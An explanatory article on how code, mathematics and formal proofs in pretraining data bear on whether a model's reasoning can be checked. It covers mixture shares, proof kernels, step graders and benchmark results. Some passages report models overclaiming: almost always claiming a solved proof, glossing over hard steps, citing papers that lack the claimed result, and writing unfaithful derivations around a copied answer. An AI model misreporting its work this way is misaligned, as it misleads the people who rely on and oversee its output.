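# How code, mathematics and formal text in pretraining affect whether a model's reasoning can be checked

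## Pretraining mixtures and what it means for reasoning to be checkable

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are units of text such as short words, pieces of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, developers run the network over trillions of tokens and adjust its parameters at each position to give the actual next token a higher probability. This lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula has no term for truth or reasoning. A pretrained model that writes out arithmetic line by line does so because its training text contained many documents with arithmetic in that layout.

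A training corpus combines sources such as web pages, papers, program code and mathematics, and the *mixture share* of a source is the fraction of all training tokens that comes from it. If source i has share wᵢ and the model's average loss on it is Lᵢ, training lowers the sum of wᵢLᵢ. The shares add up to 1, so more of one source means less of the others, which complicates experiments on the effect of any one source. A *fixed-budget comparison* keeps the total number of tokens the same. For example, it might compare a model trained on 100 billion tokens of text with one trained on 80 billion tokens of text and 20 billion of code, so it measures the combined effect of adding code and removing text. An *additive comparison* keeps all 100 billion tokens of text and adds 25 billion tokens of code. Code again has a 20 percent share, but the second model also trains for longer.

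Developers rarely keep the data mixture constant throughout training. In *mid-training*, a late stage that some teams call annealing, they give selected data a larger share, usually while lowering the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a model from the Allen Institute for AI trains first on mostly web data, then on more strictly filtered web text together with specialised material, much of it synthetic, to build mathematical skill. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) call the same kind of stage cooldown in *To Code, or Not to Code?*.

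In reinforcement learning, which comes later still, the model generates attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. When a program can do the scoring, such as by running tests on code, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists it among the methods used after pretraining. This stage confounds studies of pretraining mixtures because it also shapes how a model sets out its reasoning, so a habit in a finished chatbot may not come from the pretraining data.

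### The kinds of data

One small problem will do for illustration. Three boxes hold 12 pens each, and 5 of the pens are broken. How many pens work? The answer is 31. Training text that bears on such a problem comes in several kinds:

| Kind | What it is | A short sample |
|---|---|---|
| Pure code | Standalone executable programs, without explanatory text around them | `def intact(boxes, size, broken): return boxes * size - broken` |
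| Mixed code and text | Code interleaved with explanation, as in notebooks and question-and-answer pages | "Mind the brackets: `3 * 12 - 5` gives 31, but `3 * (12 - 5)` gives 21, because it takes five pens out of every box." |
| Mathematical prose | Definitions, arguments and explanations in ordinary mathematical language | "If n boxes hold k pens each and b pens are broken, then nk − b pens work." |
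| Worked solution | A problem followed by the intermediate steps that lead to its answer | "4 boxes of 10 pens, 3 broken. 4 × 10 = 40. 40 − 3 = 37. Answer: 37." |
| Formal text | Text in a language with exact rules that a program can check, such as a Lean or Isabelle proof | `theorem boxes (n k : Nat) : n * k = k * n := Nat.mul_comm n k` |

The Lean line proves that n boxes of k pens hold as many pens as k boxes of n.

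Two papers on the effect of "code" may be about rather different text, because the rules and thresholds for sorting a corpus vary. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, count a file as code mainly if it comes from GitHub, is meant to solve a programming problem and is still more than 60 percent code after comments and boilerplate are removed. They put notebooks, Markdown documents and question-and-answer pages in a separate category, but group proofs, derivations and problem–solution pairs together as mathematics. Aryabumi and colleagues use one group for markup languages such as HTML and another for "code-adjacent" material, which covers notebooks, forum threads and the change records of software projects.

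Developers also produce the same solution in several forms. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the successor to OLMo 2, the team had a model generate 100 problems similar to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The team then produced solutions as Python programs, along with conversational English discussing those solutions. This yielded 898 million tokens of English and 241 million tokens of Python.

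### Published shares

Zhao and colleagues estimate that code typically makes up about 10 to 30 percent of a general-purpose model's pretraining corpus. The share has risen over time, from 4.5 percent for Meta's Llama 2 to 17 percent for Llama 3, according to Aryabumi and colleagues. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) lists a mixture of 70 percent English text, 15 percent text in other languages and 15 percent source code, with no separate entry for mathematics.

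Newer open models come with fuller accounts of their pretraining mixtures. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed, for the model Soofi S.

| Source and stage | Tokens | Code | Mathematics | Question-and-answer or reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 6.9% | 2.6% web pages, 0.9% papers | none listed |
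| *Olmo 3*, mid-training | 100 billion | 20% | 19%, all synthetic | 8% long reasoning texts, plus general question-and-answer data |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, phase 1 | 23.5 trillion | 14.0% | 6.4% | 11.1% in science and mathematics |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano*, phase 2 | 1.5 trillion | 14.0% | 12.5% | 22.3% in science and mathematics |
| Droste and colleagues, phase 1 | 20 trillion | 14.6% | 6.0% | 10.4% |
| Droste and colleagues, phase 2 | 6.6 trillion | 16.4% | 5.2% | 11.8% |

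Code's share of Olmo 3's training data is below the "typical" range for most of training and reaches 20 percent only in a stage that accounts for under 2 percent of the tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports higher code shares of 23, 42 and 59 percent in the three successive training phases of a model designed with programming in mind.

A single percentage for a whole training run doesn't show when the model was trained on the data. Nemotron 3 Nano's mathematics share nearly doubles in phase 2, but this raises the average for the whole run only from 6.4 to about 6.8 percent, because phase 2 begins after 94 percent of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the larger Super model uses the same mixture but switches to phase 2 after 80 percent of training.

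A source's share of the training mixture also counts repeated text. The Olmo 3 team had 137 billion tokens of GitHub code and trained on 409 billion, so the model trained on the average file about three times. It trained on the average mathematical web page between four and five times.

The category labels also need careful reading. Of the code tokens that Droste and colleagues list for phase 1 of Soofi S, nearly two fifths come from web pages that mix code with tutorials, documentation and forum answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists such pages separately, at 1.3 percent, outside its 14.0 percent of code. Although the two reports give almost equal totals for code, code from repositories is only about 9 percent of the Soofi S phase. Worked solutions are even harder to find in such tables, since they appear under mathematics, reasoning and "SFT-style" data, which is text in the question-and-response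 format of later fine-tuning.

Formal proofs are scarce in the training data of all these models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces the composition of OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, in which mathematical proofs and mathematical code together supply 11.8 billion tokens, compared with 83.0 billion for ordinary code. Olmo 3's pretraining table has no entry for proofs. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA started with 580,000 theorems in ordinary language and produced 300,000 examples that pair a formal statement with a Lean proof, but it used them in fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and they made up only 2 percent of the fine-tuning data. *Nemotron 3 Super* adds synthetic problems in formal logic to pretraining, but a language model both generated and evaluated them, so they were not formally checked.

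The Olmo 3 team chose its data mixture by training many tiny models on different mixtures, fitting a regression to predict performance from the mixture, and picking the mixture with the best predicted average. They measured performance as the probability a model assigned to reference answers on a set of benchmarks, so the choice did not take into account whether an outsider could check the model's own steps.

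Most developers of frontier models do not publish their pretraining mixtures. *OLMo* (2024) noted that pretraining data often stayed unreleased even for open models, and two years later Droste and colleagues found that most releases still disclosed little more about training than a total token count. Partial disclosure is also common. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts web text at about 49 percent of its first phase and 38 percent of its second. The shares for Nemotron 3 Nano are public, but NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, the recipe for repeating its pretraining, covers only a subset of the original data and warns that results will differ. Evidence on the effects of mixtures therefore comes mainly from open models and from small models trained for the purpose, and applying it to the most widely used systems requires extrapolation.

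### One answer in four forms

Back to the pens. A model might reply with the bare answer:

> 31

Someone who already knows the answer can compare. Nobody else can do much with it short of solving the problem again.

It might instead write a prose solution:

> Three boxes of 12 pens hold 3 × 12 = 36 pens. Five are broken, so 36 − 5 = 31 pens work.

A *derivation*, also called a chain of thought, is the sequence of steps a model writes before or with its answer. In a math word problem, a person can accept or reject each step, including the choice of operation. A simple program can find the equations and recompute them, but it cannot judge whether they fit the wording of the problem.

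The third form is a Python program:

```python
total = 3 * 12
working = total - 5
print(working)
```

An interpreter runs the program and prints 31. By recording the variables as it runs (`total` is 36, then `working` is 31), it also produces a *trace*, a derivation that lists the successive states of a known procedure. The arithmetic is not in doubt, because the interpreter did it, but the program could still model the problem incorrectly. With `3 + 12` in the first line, it would run without error and print 10.

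Last, a statement with proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics:

```lean
theorem pens_left : 3 * 12 - 5 = 31 := by decide
```

The part before `:=` is the claim, and `by decide` is the proof, an instruction to settle the claim by computation. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs, accepts the theorem only if the proof establishes exactly that claim. The kernel can't check whether `3 * 12 - 5` correctly represents the problem about pens, so someone still has to confirm that. For a theorem with a page of definitions, this can be harder than reading the prose version. The interpreter, the kernel and the human reader are all *checkers*, meaning anything outside the model that can accept or reject a step or an answer, and each can fail in different ways.

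### Correct, checkable, valid, faithful

"Good reasoning" in a model's output refers to at least four properties, and even on a problem this small, an output can have some of them without the others.

The *correct* answer here is 31. A derivation is *checkable* if its steps are explicit enough for a checker to accept or reject each one. Suppose a model writes, "Adding up the boxes and allowing for the damaged pens, we get 31." The answer is correct, but the derivation is not checkable because the model mentions its steps without showing the arithmetic.

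A step is *valid* if it follows from what precedes it, and a derivation is valid if all its steps are. Consider "3 × 12 = 35, and 35 − 5 = 31." This derivation is checkable, and a checker would reject both equations, but the errors cancel, so the answer is still correct. Scores on standard benchmarks do not reflect the difference. *Nemotron 3 Super*, for example, scores GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by exact match of the answer, so this derivation would earn the same credit as a valid one.

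A derivation is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose the prompt accidentally includes an answer key with "31" in it, and the model copies the number but writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 5 = 31" in front of it. Every step is valid, but the derivation is unfaithful because the steps did not produce the answer. Checking the equations would not reveal this, but changing the key to 29 could: if the model then answers 29, its answer did not come from the arithmetic.

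The four properties do not form a hierarchy in which each implies the ones before it. A model that actually makes a multiplication error, writes "3 × 12 = 35, 35 − 5 = 30" and answers 30 has given a faithful derivation that is neither valid nor correct. For some purposes this is the more useful output, because it shows where the mistake happened. Faithfulness is necessary when someone reads the steps as evidence about the model, such as what it relied on, whether it used something it should not have, or how it will behave when the numbers change. A mathematician who only wants to know whether a theorem holds does not need it, and can accept a verified proof regardless of how the model found it. With a program, if the system reports the interpreter's output as its answer, then the program did produce that answer, but this does not explain why the model wrote that program rather than another.

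Code, worked solutions and proofs state their steps unusually explicitly, so a model pretrained on more of them may also write out its own steps more explicitly. But next-token prediction rewards likely continuations, so a model could learn to write text that looks like a derivation without using the steps to reach its answer. This raises three questions about the pretraining mixture. Does it change the form of what a model writes, so that a checker has more to work with? Does that form reflect the computation behind the answer? And does any gain carry over to informal subjects such as law, history or policy, where no interpreter or proof kernel can check the steps?

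## How a derivation is checked and how checkability is measured

Most mathematical benchmarks use the simplest check available, which compares the model's final answer with a stored one and ignores the steps before it. This check doesn't work for many problems because they have no final answer, such as proving that a formula holds for every n. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) gives this as one reason for not evaluating proofs this way. On a yes/no question, a guess is right half the time, so *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark built on research problems, doesn't report answer accuracy.

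Running a program shows what it computes for one input, and test cases cover only the inputs someone has written down. A function that returns `boxes * size - broken` passes any test with sensible numbers but returns −4 for one box of 12 pens with 16 broken. A program can also run without errors and still not fit the word problem.

Computer algebra systems such as SymPy work on formulas instead of numbers. Given the step (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, SymPy can expand the left side and confirm the equation for every n at once, whereas an interpreter could only try individual values. SymPy can also miss errors. It simplifies x²/x to x, although x²/x has no value at x = 0, so a derivation that divides by zero may pass. Richardson's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide equality in every case for expressions that freely combine polynomials, exponentials, sines and absolute values. Many steps in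 a proof, such as "It is enough to consider odd n", are not equations, so the system cannot check them by expanding a formula.

### Proof kernels and the statement problem

A proof assistant can check a step like that if someone writes it in the assistant's language. Its kernel checks every inference against the rules of the logic, whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so a user has to trust only the kernel and the axioms.

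Graders still have to guard against tricks. The *OpenFrontiers* grader first rejects any Lean file that contains new axioms, code that extends Lean, or `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile. It then compiles the submission and a reference statement in separate sandboxes, replays the proof in Lean's kernel, and compares the submitted statement and its definitions with the reference. A second, independent program repeats the comparison and the replay, and a problem counts as solved only if both accept the submission.

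The comparison with a reference is necessary because the kernel works only on Lean text, and no rule of Lean's logic connects a formal statement to a question in English. Suppose a careless problem-setter writes that 40 of the 36 pens are broken. Lean will accept this:

```lean
theorem pens_left : 3 * 12 - 40 = 0 := by decide
```

Lean reads bare numerals as natural numbers, and its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. A subtraction that gives −4 in the ordinary integers therefore gives 0 in Lean, and a theorem stating that the result is 0 is true under Lean's definition but false for the integers. Contradictory assumptions are a more serious problem, because any conclusion follows from them. If a formal statement accidentally assumes a natural number smaller than 0, the kernel will correctly accept a proof of any conclusion.

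*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports on four Lean solutions to a conjecture in a mathematics challenge. One was a correct and complete formal proof, two had major issues and did not formalise the theorem statement, and one proved only partial results. If solvers must prove a fixed formal statement, they cannot substitute a different one, but the fixed statement may itself be wrong. Under the *OpenFrontiers* rules, the organisers therefore freeze a problem and review its statement if a submission proves the opposite of the expected answer or settles a problem listed as open.

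### Translating prose into logic

Models mostly write prose, which must be translated before a solver can check it. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) does this step by step. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turns each step into a formula of first-order logic, a formal language for objects, their properties and relations, and words such as "all" and "some". The Z3 solver then tests whether the formulas accepted so far contradict or entail the new one. If they do neither, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver tries again. A derivation passes only if every step ends up entailed. Otherwise the system labels the failing step contradictory, ungrounded (no adequate premise found) or untranslatable.

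In the running example of Feng and colleagues, Charlie was born in 2005, and the conclusion of one step is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The missing premise is that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. They say the system would report "Charlie is at most 15" as inconsistent with this premise. By their own definitions it would not, because an upper bound of 18 allows an age of 15 or less. A contradiction would also require a lower bound, which the formula doesn't contain. This is a small error, but translation into formulas introduces errors of this kind, because the English sentence "he is 18 or thereabouts" implies a lower bound that the formula omits.

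| Dataset | Subject | Derivations that pass | Correct answers among those that pass | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Small sets of facts and rules | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A derivation that passes is more likely to have a correct answer, though only slightly more likely on the biomedical questions. On the biomedical and tax questions, most derivations with correct answers do not pass. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for premises, pass rates dropped to 3.3 percent or less on all three datasets, so nearly every pass depends on premises that a language model supplied. A language model, this time used as a judge, rated 84 to 93 percent of the common-sense premises acceptable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a pass shows only that the translation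 follows from the premises, and that the translation or the premises may be wrong. Their precision figure counts correct answers, not valid steps, so it is indirect evidence about the reasoning.

### Trained graders and expert readers

A process reward model is a language model trained to score the steps of a derivation. It takes the problem and the steps so far and scores the latest step. It needs no translation and applies to any step, but its score is a prediction. Its accuracy depends heavily on the training labels. Math-Shepherd, an early example, labels a step by how often continuations from it reach the correct final answer, so an invalid step can get a good label if its error cancels out later.

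*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested such graders on 3,400 solutions in which experts had marked the earliest error. Existing graders mostly failed on problems harder than school and standard competition mathematics, and did worse than general models that were only prompted to criticise each step. The labels used to train graders remain their main weakness. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a grader trained on automatically produced step labels scored very low on the same test, and that the best result came from a grader with large-scale step supervision.

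General models are also unreliable graders of whole proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave three models a marking scheme and a verified solution, then compared their marks with those of human experts. The experts gave solutions by the model QwQ 1.2 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 23.8. OpenAI's o4-mini came much closer to the experts but favoured solutions by OpenAI models. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs to produce 48 candidate solutions. None of the 20 models they evaluated matched the agreement between two human experts.

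The two experts' agreement was itself modest. They gave the same mark, on a scale from 0 to 7, to 58 percent of the solutions and came within one point on 85 percent. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues added annotators to each solution until three agreed, up to five in total, and discarded about 30 percent of solutions for lack of agreement. The first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the flawed solutions kept from the hardest problem set.

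Part of the disagreement comes from differing standards of proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies. The policy for rigorous olympiad solutions treats a missing non-trivial argument as a substantial fault even if the strategy is clear. The policy for research-level solutions treats the same gap as minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it. So "valid" has a definite meaning for a kernel, but for an expert reader it depends on how much a proof may leave out.

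### Coverage, step validity and answer accuracy

Three separate measures describe what a checker finds. *Coverage* is the share of steps to which the checker applies. *Step validity* is the share of those steps that pass. If a derivation has n steps, and the checker can decide m of them and accepts v, coverage is m/n and step validity is v/m. *Answer accuracy* is the share of final answers that are correct, whatever precedes them. With a simple program that recomputes equations, four answers to the original problem (three boxes of 12 pens, 5 broken) come out as follows:

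| Derivation | Coverage | Step validity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 12 = 36. Broken pens don't count. 36 − 5 = 31." | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | Correct |
| "3 × 12 = 35. 35 − 5 = 31." | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Correct |
| "3 + 12 = 15. 15 − 5 = 10." | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Wrong |
| "Allowing for the damage, we get 31." | 0 of 1 | Undefined | Correct |

The derivation that adds 3 and 12 gets a perfect score on both coverage and step validity because the program checks only the arithmetic, whereas a human reader would reject the opening step for using the wrong operation. Both measures therefore mean little unless the checker is named. Step validity alone is also easy to inflate, because a model that writes its hard steps so vaguely that the checker skips them will score better than one that spells them out and gets some wrong. VeriCoT's pass rate avoids this by counting untranslatable steps as failures,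 but it combines coverage and validity in one number, so a low rate in tax law may come from bad reasoning or from steps that could not be translated.

A long derivation can easily contain an error even when each step is very likely to be valid. If each of 30 steps is independently valid with probability 0.98, the derivation is valid with probability 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55. With 100 steps, the probability falls to about 0.13. For a 30-step derivation to be valid nine times out of ten, each step must be valid with probability of about 0.9965.

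Real errors are not independent, because some problems are harder than others and a wrong step often leads to more. With the same average of 98 percent, the share of fully valid 30-step derivations could be as high as 98 percent, if all the errors fell in a few derivations where every step was wrong, or as low as 40 percent, if no derivation contained more than one error. Zheng and colleagues also note that after an early mistake, such as x = 2 instead of x = 3, later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use a wrong value, so it is debatable whether they count as correct. They therefore marked only the earliest error in each solution, which shows whether the derivation is valid and where it first goes wrong but doesn't give a step validity rate.

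A checker's mistakes compound in the same way. A grader that wrongly rejects 2 percent of valid steps, again independently, will reject at least one step in about 45 percent of valid 30-step derivations.

### Right answers with wrong steps

ProcessBench provided the first broad count of how often models reach correct answers through invalid steps. Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve Qwen and Llama models and selected equal numbers with correct and incorrect final answers. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution, with the reference solutions available.

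| Problem set | Level | Solutions with a correct answer | Share of these with an invalid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 51.8% |

All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are out of date for current models. The figures also include missing justifications, not only false statements. But the trend across problem sets matters for any study that relies on answers, because accuracy indicates validity fairly well on school problems but poorly on olympiad problems.

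In 2025, Petrov and colleagues tested eleven models on problems that require proofs. Each model attempted each of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad four times, and two experts marked every solution. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, although leading models at the time rivalled top human competitors in contests that score only the final answer. The models rarely failed because of calculation errors. Their most common faults were unjustified leaps of logic, and they often dismissed a crucial step as trivial. They also almost always claimed to have solved the problem. In one case, the final answer was wrong even though the model had derived the right one. QwQ correctly worked out that every even number solves one of the problems, but gave only the number 2 as its final answer.

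Newer systems have exceeded those scores. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models took part officially in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and received 30 out of 42 points from the contest's graders, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Four of its proofs earned full marks. The other two earned two points in total, although both had passed the system's final selection panel, so a proof can pass a system's internal checks and still fail with expert readers. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems under a standard that gives no points if any essential step lacks a proof. That result is weaker evidence than official marks, because another model audited the proofs and past medallists reviewed the audits.

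The best evidence for research mathematics comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), at least two expert referees examined each of 39 anonymous solutions. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. The referees repeatedly found that solutions explained routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. An automatic checker that applies only to routine algebra would give such a proof high step validity and miss the gap. Referees also disagreed with each other, so *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which built a test for automatic graders, excluded the most error-prone of the four systems and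 kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. Of roughly 30 solutions, 16 remained, and 13 of those were flawed.

On 14 October 2026, First Proof (2026) published results for ten new problems. ProofCouncil, a system that combines several companies' models, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, whose weights are public, solved none. This time a wrong proof could lower the score, while a blank counted as zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that "solved" allows for minor, easily corrected errors, and advises against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. Even so, expert readers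 now accept most of what the best systems write on problems of this kind, which was far from true of olympiad proofs in early 2025.

### What formalisation adds

This kind of evidence takes a lot of expert work to produce. First Proof needed about 30 expert referees for each of the two rounds described above, and in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, organiser Lauren Williams calls the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". Two OpenAI releases show how formal proofs change the work. In February 2026 the company published prose attempts at an earlier set of First Proof problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* conceded that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, this time with Lean proofs. According to a company statement quoted by thezvi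 in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, people used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each one.

A reader had to examine every step of the February attempts. For the August results, the Lean kernel can check the steps of the formal version, so the reader only has to check the theorem statement and the definitions behind it. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem, and that none of the ten results had been through peer review. The formalisation is stronger evidence for the theorem than for the manuscript's proof, because it came after the manuscript, and a bad step in the manuscript could have been fixed in the Lean version.

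A kernel also does not check whether a proof is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found existing solutions in the literature. Lean proofs of those solutions would have passed the kernel's check. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of Erdős problems and publicly corrected the claim, has since helped to build a stricter test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom). It consists of 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and requires a proof or disproof of each in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent with a budget of $300 per problem. This low score reflects the difficulty of the problems as well as the demands of Lean, so comparing it with First Proof's seven out of ten does not show how much formalisation lowers scores.

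### What mixture studies measure instead

Studies of pretraining mixtures mostly use measures that require fewer resources than any of these. They may train dozens of small models, many of them too weak to write a proof worth refereeing.

Benchmark accuracy is the most common measure. If a new pretraining mixture raises accuracy on multi-step problems, the model may be writing better steps, but it may also have better recall or arithmetic. Checkability can also change while accuracy stays about the same. When Feng and colleagues showed a model the faults that VeriCoT had found and asked it to revise its derivations, pass rates rose by 8 to 15 percentage points on the three datasets, while accuracy changed by less than 2 points in either direction. Benchmark scores would show little or no benefit from a pretraining mixture that had the same effect.

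Another measure is the model's loss on reference solutions, which is the pretraining loss averaged only over the tokens of a stored solution, with the problem as context. It varies smoothly, so it can separate small models that all score near zero on a benchmark. It also reflects form, because a low loss means that the model gives high probability to steps laid out in that way. But the model receives the correct preceding text at every position instead of writing its own solution, so a model that would have written 3 × 12 = 35 still gets "36 − 5 =" before it predicts the next result. The average also gives wording the same weight as mathematics. In a 40-token solution with four tokens of calculated results, better predictions of the other 36 can lower the loss even as predictions of the results get worse. Comparing the loss on an explicit solution with the loss on a terse one to the same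 problem would better show which form the model favors, but not whether its own steps would be valid.

Checking for balanced brackets is a narrower test, suited to work on code and artificial languages. The model has to close every bracket it opens in the right order, which requires tracking nested structure over some distance. A missing bracket lowers coverage, because an interpreter or proof assistant will reject the expression before checking anything else. Balanced brackets are only weak evidence that a derivation is valid. For example, `3 * (12 - 5)` and `(3 * 12) - 5` are both balanced, but only the second gives the number of working pens.

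## What changing the share of code does

In 2022 Fu and Khot conjectured that training on code was at least part of the reason OpenAI's second series of GPT-3 models was better at step-by-step reasoning than the first. They compared finished proprietary models, so they could not separate the effect of code from OpenAI's other changes between the two series.

*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) explains why open models do not remove this difficulty. Meta's Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 with further training on code, so the two models differ in their total amount of training as well as in their amount of code. A single pair of models also can't show how the effect changes with the share of code. Comparisons of finished models have produced conflicting results. Petty and colleagues cite one study in which code helped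 models keep track of the entities in a text, and another that found no benefit on tasks from cognitive psychology. To measure the effect of code, researchers have to train models that differ in little else and decide what to hold constant.

### Fixed budgets and added code

Let m be the share of code in the training data. In a fixed-budget comparison, where N_total is constant,

N_code = m × N_total and N_text = (1 − m) × N_total.

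In an additive comparison, where N_text is constant,

N_total = N_text / (1 − m), and therefore N_code = N_text × m / (1 − m).

Petty and colleagues used both designs, starting from 132 billion tokens of web text. The formulas give the following amounts, in billions of tokens:

| Share of code | Fixed budget | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 132 text | 132 text |
| 25% | 99 text, 33 code | 132 text, 44 code |
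| 50% | 66 text, 66 code | 132 text, 132 code |
| 90% | 13 text, 119 code | 132 text, 1,188 code |

The fixed-budget experiments went up to 90 percent code, but the additive ones stopped at 50 percent because the total amount of training data in that design grows without limit as the code share, m, approaches 1.

Neither design isolates the effect of code, because a fixed-budget model sees less text and an additive model trains for longer. To account for the longer training, Petty and colleagues also trained text-only models on each of the larger totals. Comparing a model trained on 132 billion tokens of text and 132 billion of code with one trained on the text alone shows what the added code does. Comparing the same mixed model with one trained on 264 billion tokens of text is a fixed-budget comparison at twice the size, and it shows whether code was a better use of the extra training than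 more text.

### Steps supplied in the prompt

In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, an early study, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding code to text. They trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model on about 100 gigabytes of mainly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python, and compared it with PanGu, an existing text-only model of the same size. They did not include a text-only model trained for longer.

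The gains outside programming were small. The model with code scored 0.1 points higher on science questions, 1.7 points higher on questions from China's judicial examination, 3.9 points higher on analogies and 4.5 points higher on a logic test. Every logic score that Ma and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/22, so the test probably had 22 questions and the gain was probably one more correct answer. The model with code also outscored a text-only model with 13 billion parameters on all of these tests except logic.

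None of these tests required the model to write any reasoning. For each question, Ma and colleagues put each candidate answer into a template and took the model's choice to be the version it gave the highest probability. They then repeated two of the tests with a chain of thought in the prompt, but the steps came from the datasets rather than the model.

| Test | Training data | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with supplied steps | Gain in points |
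|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science) | Text | 45.93 | 68.76 | 22.8 |
| ScienceQA (science) | Text and code | 46.06 | 70.30 | 24.2 |
| E-KAR (analogies) | Text | 32.24 | 69.55 | 37.3 |
| E-KAR (analogies) | Text and code | 36.12 | 72.84 | 36.7 |

Supplied chain-of-thought steps helped the model with code 1.4 points more than the model without code on science, but 0.6 points less on analogies, where it was already ahead without them. These gains don't support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the model with code makes better use of a chain of thought, which they base on its having the highest accuracy when the steps are present. Even a clear difference in gains would show only that code helps a model use steps it is given. The model could still write steps of its own that no checker could follow.

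The two models also differ in more than code. Petty and colleagues estimate that the text-only model trained on about 26.5 billion tokens and the model with code on about 42 billion, although the description of the data is ambiguous. The models also have different numbers of attention heads, somewhat different optimiser settings and different tokenizers, with vocabularies of 40,000 and about 130,000 entries. Any of these differences could produce a gain of one or two points. The largest change outside programming was a drop from 15.3 to 8.7 on DuReader, a reading test that scores how much the model's written answer overlaps with a reference answer.

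### How much code, and when

Aryabumi and colleagues varied the share of code more widely while keeping the amount of training fixed. They trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. The average score on reasoning tests in ordinary language was highest at 25 percent code, 3.4 percent above the text-only model. It fell little up to 75 percent code, then dropped quickly, to 18.3 percent below the text-only model at 100 percent. Scores on factual questions declined from the start, by 3.4 percent at 25 percent code and 31 percent at 75 percent.

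These are relative changes. If the text-only model had averaged 50 percent on the reasoning tests, a 3.4 percent gain would be 1.7 points.

Changing when the model saw the code had larger effects. With a budget of 400 billion tokens, a model trained on half code and half text throughout beat a text-only model by 3.2 percent on the reasoning tests. A model trained on code for the first 200 billion tokens, then on text with 10 percent code, beat it by 8.8 percent. The second schedule used slightly more code overall, about 55 percent, so its advantage can't come from using less code. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because Aryabumi and colleagues report a difference of 2.9 percent when they compare the two schedules directly, but the gains over the text-only model imply about 5.4 percent. The two schedules ranked the same in models with 2.8 billion parameters.

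Code also helped at the end of training. Aryabumi and colleagues gave their best model a cooldown of 40 billion tokens of selected text, mathematics and instruction data, once with 20 percent code and once with none. The version with code improved by 3.6 percent on reasoning and 20 percent on programming, while the version without code didn't improve on either.

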